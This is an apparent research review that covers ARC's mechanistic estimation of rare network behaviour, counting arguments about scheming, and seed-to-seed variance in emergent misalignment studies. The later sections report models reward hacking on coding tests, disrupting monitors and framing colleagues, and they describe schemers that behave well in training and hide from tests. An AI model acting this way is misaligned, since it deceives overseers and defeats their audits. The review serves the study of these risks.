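The results for rare events matter most for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability that the input exceeds 3. They gave sampling about as much compute as their method used, which was enough for 5,695 samples. If the true probability is one in a million, that many samples will contain no event 99.4 percent of the time, and a single event would make the estimate about 176 times too high.

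The mechanistic estimates had a typical error below 30 percent in some tests where the probability was 100 times lower than 1 in 5,695. They beat every alternative until the probability was nearly 10,000 times lower than that, when no method did much better than guessing zero.

One alternative used samples to estimate the mean and variance of the final input, then assumed a normal distribution. Also estimating the third cumulant from samples gave better results, and calculating it from the weights was better still. The extra cumulants help most when estimating the probability of extreme values, because small departures from a normal distribution have a large effect on that probability.

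### Why training breaks the method

Cumulant propagation relies on each neuron's input being a sum of many weakly dependent terms. Training can make these terms strongly dependent, including in ways that low-order cumulants don't capture.

Suppose three signals are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the third is always the product of the other two. Every pair is uncorrelated, so a method that tracks only means and covariances would treat all three as independent and estimate a 1/8 chance that they are all +1. The true chance is 1/4, because the third signal is +1 whenever the other two are.

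A third-order cumulant captures this relation, but training could also make one signal equal to the product of 19 others. Every cumulant that links fewer than all 20 signals would then be zero. A layer of 1,000 neurons has about 3 × 10⁴¹ groups of 20, far too many to track, so an estimator would have to know which group matters.

ARC proposes to supply this information as "advice", extra data specifying which higher-order relations the estimator should follow. The inductive step would be a second algorithm that updates the advice after every gradient step, but nobody has written it yet.

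The advice might be a new distribution for the weights, chosen so that the trained weights look like a typical draw from it. Suppose training has added uᵢvⱼ to the random weight from neuron j to neuron i. With 1,000 neurons in each layer, a million weights connect the two layers, but 2,000 numbers are enough to describe the added pattern. The estimator could then treat the weights as random values centered on that pattern instead of on zero.

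ARC doubts that this version will work as it stands. A network could begin by applying a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse) to its own weights. The structure that matters might then be in the function's output, and a compact description of the weights might not reveal it.

Structure may also need to be recorded during training because it could be impractical to find afterward. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights hid its workings this well, no practical analysis of the finished weights could uncover them. The ARC researcher argues that estimates can be reliable in such cases only if someone records each piece of structure as training adds it.

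### The no-coincidence conjecture

ARC expects useful advice to exist because of what it calls the no-coincidence principle. Under this principle, if a mathematical object has a property that would be extremely unlikely by chance, there should be a structural reason for it. One example would be a trained network whose average output is many standard deviations from the estimate for random networks. The principle allows simple estimates to be badly wrong, but implies that there is an explanation when they are.

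The computational version of the conjecture, which remains unproved, makes this more precise for circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. It concerns a property that almost no random circuit has. If it is true, there is a fast checking program that accepts some reasonably short piece of advice for every circuit with the property and rejects all advice for at least 99 percent of random circuits. The advice doesn't have to prove that the circuit has the property, so the conjecture is weaker than the claim that every such circuit has a short proof.

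Stating a similar conjecture for neural networks requires random networks in which the property really would be a coincidence. Wide random networks are suitable when their outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Dunbar and Aaronson showed in 2025 that, with a natural choice of weight scale, this happens exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero over standard normal inputs. Tanh meets this condition. ReLU does not, because it averages 0.40, but ReLU minus 0.40 does.

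If the outputs are independent and each is positive half the time, the chance that 100 inputs all give positive outputs is about one in 10³⁰, so a network that did this would need an explanation. But in ordinary random ReLU networks, unrelated inputs tend to produce similar outputs, which also causes initial guessing bias, so 100 positive outputs from such a network might not be surprising.

The principle also leads to a more practical goal. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, one can only hope for a mechanistic method to match sampling in general, but ARC expects it to do much better on trained networks because they have so much structure to exploit. Wu and colleagues point out that this is bold because it would mean, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, at least as efficiently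 as by having them play.

### Trained networks with a few hundred weights

ARC's *AlgZoo* shows how far current methods are from this goal. It is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time, using the same weights at each step, and output the position of the second largest.

| Neurons | Numbers in list | Weights | Accuracy | Best estimate of accuracy from the weights |
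|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | About as efficient as sampling |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | None that matches sampling |

ARC can explain the smallest network almost completely. Its task is to pick the second largest of two numbers, x₀ and x₁, which is the smaller one. The network's answer depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and depend on the region the inputs fall in. If a₀ and a₁ were equal wherever the two inputs are close together, the network would never make a mistake. In the trained network, they differ there by about one part in 2,048. This slightly tilts the boundary between the two answers, and a short calculation gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000. Sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs to estimate the rate that closely.

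Checking every region this way is impractical for larger networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the network with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work.

In the network with 432 weights, ARC worked out roughly what five of the 16 neurons do. One holds the largest number read before the latest one, or zero if all the earlier numbers were negative. Others leave out one number, find the largest of the rest, and subtract the latest number. These "leave-one-out" values are useful because removing a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest. ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99 percent accurate.

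This understanding did not produce a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and the small errors in each approximation matter when they combine. ARC says that matching sampling on this network would be "a major research breakthrough".

It isn't clear how much of the difficulty comes from training. The network has only 16 neurons and applies its weights ten times in a row, which makes it narrow and effectively deep. Wu and colleagues' method performs poorly on narrow, deep networks even when their weights are random. A better comparison would apply the same estimator to one wide, shallow network before training and at several points during it.

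### Progress on trained networks

Wu and colleagues came closest to such a test when they used their estimates to train a network. They trained a "student" network of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" network of width 16, both with four hidden layers. At each of 256 steps, gradient descent lowered a mechanistic estimate of the difference between the two networks' outputs. The student learned well, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on samples.

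One possible reason is that the accuracy guarantees cover only random networks. Another is that sampling errors vary from step to step and partly cancel, whereas a mechanistic estimate can be wrong in the same direction every time. Wu and colleagues also cite earlier work by Fischer and colleagues (2022), who trained small networks by tracking means and covariances, on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits. This suggests that simple versions of the method remain useful for at least part of training, at least in small networks.

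ARC has also reported partial progress on networks with a single, very wide hidden layer in which only the output weights are trained. This case is much easier than a deep network because the hidden neurons keep their random starting weights.

Experiments on language models are less encouraging. Hilton describes tests that estimated how often small transformers, with one to four layers, would rank a particular token highest. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The best method that used the model's internal activity split each vector in the final hidden layer into two parts and recombined parts from different samples. Assuming the two parts are independent, this creates a million artificial examples from a thousand real ones.

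On these models, the method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, which oversamples inputs likely to cause the event and then corrects for the oversampling. Importance sampling doesn't require an explanation of how the network works, but it would fail on Hilton's 2032 example if nobody could find inputs that make the harmful behavior more likely.

Since Wu and colleagues' paper appeared in May 2026, ARC's public work has mostly stayed with random networks. That month, ARC opened a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd, with $100,000 in prizes for better estimates of the behavior of random MLPs. Entrants may use any method, including sampling. By late September, ARC had posted no method for trained networks that competes with sampling.

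An early phase of the contest used networks with 32 layers and a width of 256, which should be hard for cumulant propagation. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the final phase used 16 layers and a width of 1,024, with entries due by October 17. The final-phase networks have the same depth-to-width ratio as the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues' method did well.

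### Could this work for large models?

The depth problem may be less serious for large models than it looks. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so its depth-to-width ratio is 1/128, half that of Wu and colleagues' four-layer networks. If the conjectured error formula held for transformers, GPT-3's shape would not be an obstacle. But the method doesn't yet handle attention layers, and the formula applies only to random weights.

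A stronger argument for the program is that its progress is easy to measure. Researchers who study a network's internal workings often can't tell whether an explanation omits something important. A mechanistic estimate is a number, so anyone can compare its accuracy with that of sampling using the same amount of compute. The results for random networks also show that calculation can estimate probabilities that sampling can't, which was not obvious in advance.

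The main doubt is whether the inductive step is possible. Algorithms succeed on random networks because those networks lack the kind of structure that training creates, so this success is little evidence that an algorithm can find and use that structure. The ARC researcher acknowledges that the organization does not yet fully understand any nontrivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure on simple examples would be a serious warning sign. Even if the no-coincidence principle is true, it implies only that good advice exists, and finding that advice during training could still take too much computation.

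Estimating behavior on real inputs is also difficult. Nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people will ask it for help with homework, so an estimator would have to learn this from data. ARC considers that acceptable because the world's data, unlike the model's weights, has not gone through a training process that might favor deception. The estimator would still need a mathematical description of realistic text that it could pass through the network, and this description would be much more complicated than a normal distribution. Developers would also have to define a catastrophe precisely enough to calculate its probability.

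Developers would want to train models to lower the estimated risk. Gradient descent can lower the estimate by making the model safer or by finding weights for which the estimate is too low, so an estimator that is accurate on average could still fail on the weights that training selects. Wu and colleagues' theorem guarantees only average accuracy over random draws, and a safe training method would need a much stronger guarantee.

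## Arguments about AI goals that start from random networks

Mechanistic estimates start from the weights of an existing network, but some AI safety researchers want to forecast the goals of models that haven't been trained yet. Several of their arguments treat training as a random draw from all the networks that would perform well in training. These researchers worry most about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training in order to gain power later.

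### The counting argument for scheming

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives three conditions for scheming: the model understands that it is in training, it has a goal that extends beyond the period over which training rewards it, and it performs well because it expects this to bring power to itself or other AIs later.

Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model that wants gold coins will do well, and so will one that wants the reward itself. But a model that wants as many paperclips as possible for all time could do equally well, if it concludes that collecting coins now will give it more influence later. The same is true of a model that wants staples. The counting argument is:

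1. Without scheming, only fairly specific goals lead to high reward.
2. With scheming, a very wide range of long-term goals leads to high reward.
3. More of the possible high-reward models are therefore schemers.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith does not rely on this strict version, because training may favor one type of model even if other types are more numerous. If Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, but Bob prefers Mexican food, the count is a poor guide to where he ate. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version: there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so this outcome deserves substantial probability unless someone can explain why training would avoid it.

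### The same reasoning applied to addition

Belrose and Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning wrongly implies that networks never generalize. Their example is a network trained on 992 examples of adding four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of possible functions has about 430 million digits. Nearly all the functions that fit the 992 examples give arbitrary answers for the other pairs. If training picked one of the functions that fit at random, each with equal probability, the network would get a new sum right about once in 19,999 tries, but real networks learn to add pairs they haven't seen.

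Networks can compute functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for failing on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training could produce such weights but rarely does.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favor any. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if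 we pick its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random from the whole disk. Likewise, a "random goal" has no definite probability of being harmful until someone specifies how training selects it.

### Counting weights instead of functions

Critics including Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had made a related argument for scheming, answered that we should count weights or programs instead of functions. In a hypothetical example, training is equally likely to pick any 100-bit program that fits the data. A general rule for addition takes 20 bits and the other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ programs contain the rule. A table of the training examples takes 50 bits and the other 50 determine the answers to new problems, so only 2⁵⁰ programs contain the table, although they compute many different functions. Training is about a billion times more likely to pick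 a program with the rule, so this way of counting correctly predicts generalization.

We can count schemers in the same way. Suppose a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals, which is Carlsmith's illustrative figure. Specifying one of them takes about 50 bits, and in a model with the intended goal those bits must have particular values. If almost any other goal would lead to scheming, the bits can take almost any values in a schemer, but a schemer needs s extra bits for the reasoning that connects its goal to good behavior in training. The ratio of schemers to models with the intended goal is then 2^(50 − s), which is about a thousand if s is 40 and about a thousandth if s is 60. Nobody knows what s is, and some critics of Belrose and Pope argue that it could be small because any model powerful enough to be dangerous can already plan ahead.

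Carlsmith draws a different conclusion from the 50 bits. A simpler goal would free a negligible part of the capacity of a model with a trillion weights, so it would earn the model almost no extra reward. This calculation assumes that training favors simplicity only because spare capacity can earn more reward. The other assumes that training samples goals in proportion to the number of networks that have them, in which case 50 bits matter enormously.

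On the second assumption, scheming may even be a disadvantage. Carlsmith supposes that a model can take 10,000 steps of reasoning in sequence and that a schemer uses ten of them to decide to behave well. Those steps take up 0.1 percent of the model's thinking time, while representing a concept such as honesty takes up perhaps a millionth of its capacity. Carlsmith tentatively concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal.

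In the discussion that followed, one of the two essayists said that the correct calculation counts each network in proportion to its probability under the distribution of starting weights. Because this distribution isn't uniform, on this view the calculation amounts to using the function prior and isn't a counting argument. Hubinger accepted counting over weights in principle but said that nobody understands the space of weights well enough to do it.

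Scherlis and Belrose have since measured parts of that space. They estimate that random starting weights would produce a close match to a trained Pythia model with 31 million weights about once in 10^(360 million) draws, or 1.2 billion bits. Overfitted networks that did badly on new data were rarer still, which supports the claim that counting weight settings predicts generalization. But detecting a 50-bit difference between two goals would require extraordinary precision, and the simplest version of their method underestimates the probabilities by millions of orders of magnitude. They also think real training probably doesn't sample networks exactly according to their prior probability and loss.

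Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Their addition example doesn't justify a number that low, because refuting an argument for scheming is not evidence that scheming is rare. They do offer some positive evidence. For example, networks are biased toward functions that change slowly with the input, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior sharply when it notices a chance to escape. But Teney and colleagues found that the strength of this bias depends on the architecture, and language models already respond very differently when a prompt changes slightly.

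They also question whether there are any goals to count. In the argument, a model has a separate "goal slot" that training could fill in many ways. If a model instead has many habits that different situations trigger, its goals are only a summary of its behavior, and we would have to predict the behavior before we could predict the goals.

### High and low path dependence

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) describes two extreme cases of how training selects a model. With low path dependence, similar training runs all end at essentially the same solution, the simplest one that fits the data. With high path dependence, they can end at very different models, depending on what the model learns along the way in each run.

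| | Low path dependence | High path dependence |
|---|---|---|
| What decides the outcome | The data and a general preference, such as one for simplicity | The order in which a model acquires abilities and goals |
| What an analyst has to know | Which of the solutions that fit the data is simplest for this kind of network | The steps toward each type of model, how many there are, and how much each improves performance |
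| What the analyst could infer before training | One answer that holds for every run | At best, the odds of each outcome |

An analyst would learn little from a particular set of starting weights, because they make no difference when path dependence is low and are only one of many influences on the course of training when it is high.

Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence but also considered high path dependence and mixtures of the two plausible. The evidence for high path dependence included fine-tuned BERT models that generalized differently after training on the same data, and reinforcement learning runs that succeeded or failed with identical settings. The evidence for low path dependence included grokking, where networks eventually find an exact solution, and Mingard and colleagues' finding that training and random sampling find similar functions.

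Later results complicate both views. The function prior predicts the results of training well on some small tasks, but Das and colleagues found that networks with nearly the same prior differed widely in accuracy. A well-tuned training recipe can remove the effect of the starting scale, but separate runs still produce networks that behave differently, especially on unfamiliar inputs, where a difference in goals would appear.

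### Order can matter even without chance

Carlsmith avoids the term "path dependence" because it combines several properties that can occur separately. For example, a model's goals might depend heavily on the order of its training stages and still be the same for every random seed. An analyst who knew the planned stages could then predict the goals before training.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make this kind of prediction. They trained 298 agents to find objects, such as a red cross or a black ring, in mazes. Some agents had one goal throughout training, and others had two in sequence. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it went to, for 276 pairs of objects.

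The method predicts an agent's preferences by giving each color and shape a value and adding the two to get an object's value. Training on a goal object raises its total to a fixed target and divides the increase between its features. Suppose the target is 4, all values start at zero, and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. A red ring is now worth 2, so training on it adds 1 to red and 1 to ring. The final values are 3 for red, 2 for cross and 1 for ring, so the agent should prefer a black cross to a black ring, even though it trained on the red ring last. If the agent trains on the red ring first, the method predicts the opposite preference.

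The real method also allows for some features being easier to learn than others and for confusion between features. It has 57 adjustable parameters for all 298 agents. After Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one training stage, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. They confirmed that early goals persist and can hold back the learning of later ones. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well overall, so order accounts for only a small part of the variation between agents.

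This forecast uses the training recipe and needs no information about the starting weights. But Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed, so they can't tell how much of the remaining error comes from chance. Their agents were also small convolutional networks in very simple mazes.

### From small classifiers to the goals of language models

We can infer little about a language model's goals from which functions small classifiers tend to learn, even when the evidence for that tendency is strong. Mingard and colleagues used at least 10,000 training runs to measure it, and nobody can train a large language model that many times. They also compared networks only by their answers to a small set of test examples, and a scheming model and an honest one could give the same answers to all of them.

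Developers usually shape a model's goals in post-training, which starts from pretrained weights rather than random ones. The relevant prior at that stage is the pretrained model's tendencies, which come from data as well as architecture. Random networks' preference for simple functions could still influence pretraining, but we would have to trace its effect through training on trillions of words.

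Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a pretrained model's internal activity on particular questions to predict how well aligned its answers to them would be after fine-tuning. They also tried different learning schedules to steer fine-tuning toward a better-aligned solution, and found no such solution that fitted the training data equally well. In Hubinger's terms, this looks more like low path dependence, but it concerns a single narrow fine-tuning task and models that already had most of their abilities.

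### Repeating misalignment experiments with new seeds

Most studies of misalignment train each model only a few times. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each, and did the same with secure code for comparison. Each model then completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and another language model scored the results for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code version of each model scored than the secure-code version.

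| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The other seven models showed no significant effect with either seed. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore count two models as consistently misaligned and three as inconsistent. This classification can exaggerate the seed's influence, since 0.99 counts as no effect for Llama while 1.02 counts as an effect for Qwen. The effect sizes are more informative. In all five models, the effect was 1.2 to 2.9 times as large with seed 200 as with the other seed. If neither seed were worse overall, this would happen by chance one time in 16, so it is only a weak hint that something the models shared, such as the order of the examples, made a difference.

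For reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute ran a similar test. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four models on invented documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests. They then used reinforcement learning on coding problems where the cheats worked, with two seeds per model. Both Olmo models learned to cheat with both seeds, and the two GPT-OSS models did not learn to cheat with either. The Olmo models also misbehaved in other tests:

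| Model and seed | Overall misalignment | Disrupted a monitor | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 4% | 65% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

The recipe predicted whether a model would learn to cheat, but the seed affected what other misbehavior came with it. When the prompts also described the cheats, the 7B model framed a colleague in 44 percent of cases with seed 1 and 71 percent with seed 2, and neither seed was consistently worse. Some of the differences may come from timing, because Golechha and colleagues chose the tested checkpoints by hand, from soon after cheating had peaked.

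The two 32B runs have nearly the same overall score but different kinds of misbehavior. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehavior separately across eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. They also found that models with similar overall rates could have very different mixes of misbehavior. Two runs with the same overall score may therefore need different safeguards.

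More runs give a better idea of the spread between seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five copies of each model on each dataset, changing only the seed. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with a billion weights scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another. Some of that gap came from randomness in generating the answers. Other studies repeat their runs but don't show the spread. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), for instance, used three seeds per experiment and reported only the average.

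Small changes to the training data can matter too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once. But after the researchers evened out superficial differences in the data while keeping its meaning, the models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. For these arguments, then, two training runs don't share a recipe if their data differs in details such as formatting.

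### Fine-tuning seeds and pretraining seeds

All the language-model experiments above vary the seed of fine-tuning or reinforcement learning but start from the same pretrained weights. A new fine-tuning seed can change the order of the examples and the starting values of any newly added weights, but not the random weights that pretraining started from. The results therefore provide no evidence about how a model's goals depend on its original initialization.

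They probably also understate how much two separately developed models could differ, because they leave out the variance between pretrained models. In Yang and Park's small geography models, the pretraining seed accounted for most of the variance on a later task. Nobody has measured how much of the variance in misaligned behavior it accounts for in large models.

### Whether auditing one run vouches for another

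Suppose a developer audits a model, finds no problem, and then trains another one with the same recipe and a new seed. With very low path dependence, the audit would cover the new model too. With high path dependence, it would show only that the recipe sometimes produces a safe model. Even a perfect audit of a few runs leaves a lot of uncertainty. The table shows the largest share of bad runs that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence:

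| Runs audited, all clean | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bad runs could be as high as | 95% | 78% | 45% | 26% | 5% |

Two seeds, the number used in both of the larger misalignment studies above, can therefore show that a recipe is unreliable but not that it is safe. Evidence about how the behavior arises, or a result that barely varies between runs, could justify more confidence.

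A safeguard tuned on one run can also fail on the next. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint before insecure-code training caused detectable misalignment. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A developer who audited the first run and then stopped the second at step 24 would have gotten a misaligned model.

The safest practice is to audit the exact weights that will be deployed and to repeat the audit after any retraining. A model with identical weights needs no new audit, whether it was copied or retrained reproducibly. Mechanistic estimates might one day make audits more thorough, but the method of Wu and colleagues has good guarantees only for networks at initialization.

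Auditing more runs helps only if the tests can distinguish between the possible goals. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents trained to find cheese in a maze did well on levels where the intended goal and a simpler substitute led to the same place, whichever training method the researchers used. The researchers could identify the agents that had learned the substitute only on levels where the two goals led to different places. Developers can build such tests when they can guess the substitute, and adding similar cases to training can correct the agent's goal. In an earlier experiment, an agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, and moving the coin in a few percent of training levels fixed this. A schemer would be harder to expose or correct, because it would try to recognize the tests and behave well in all of them.
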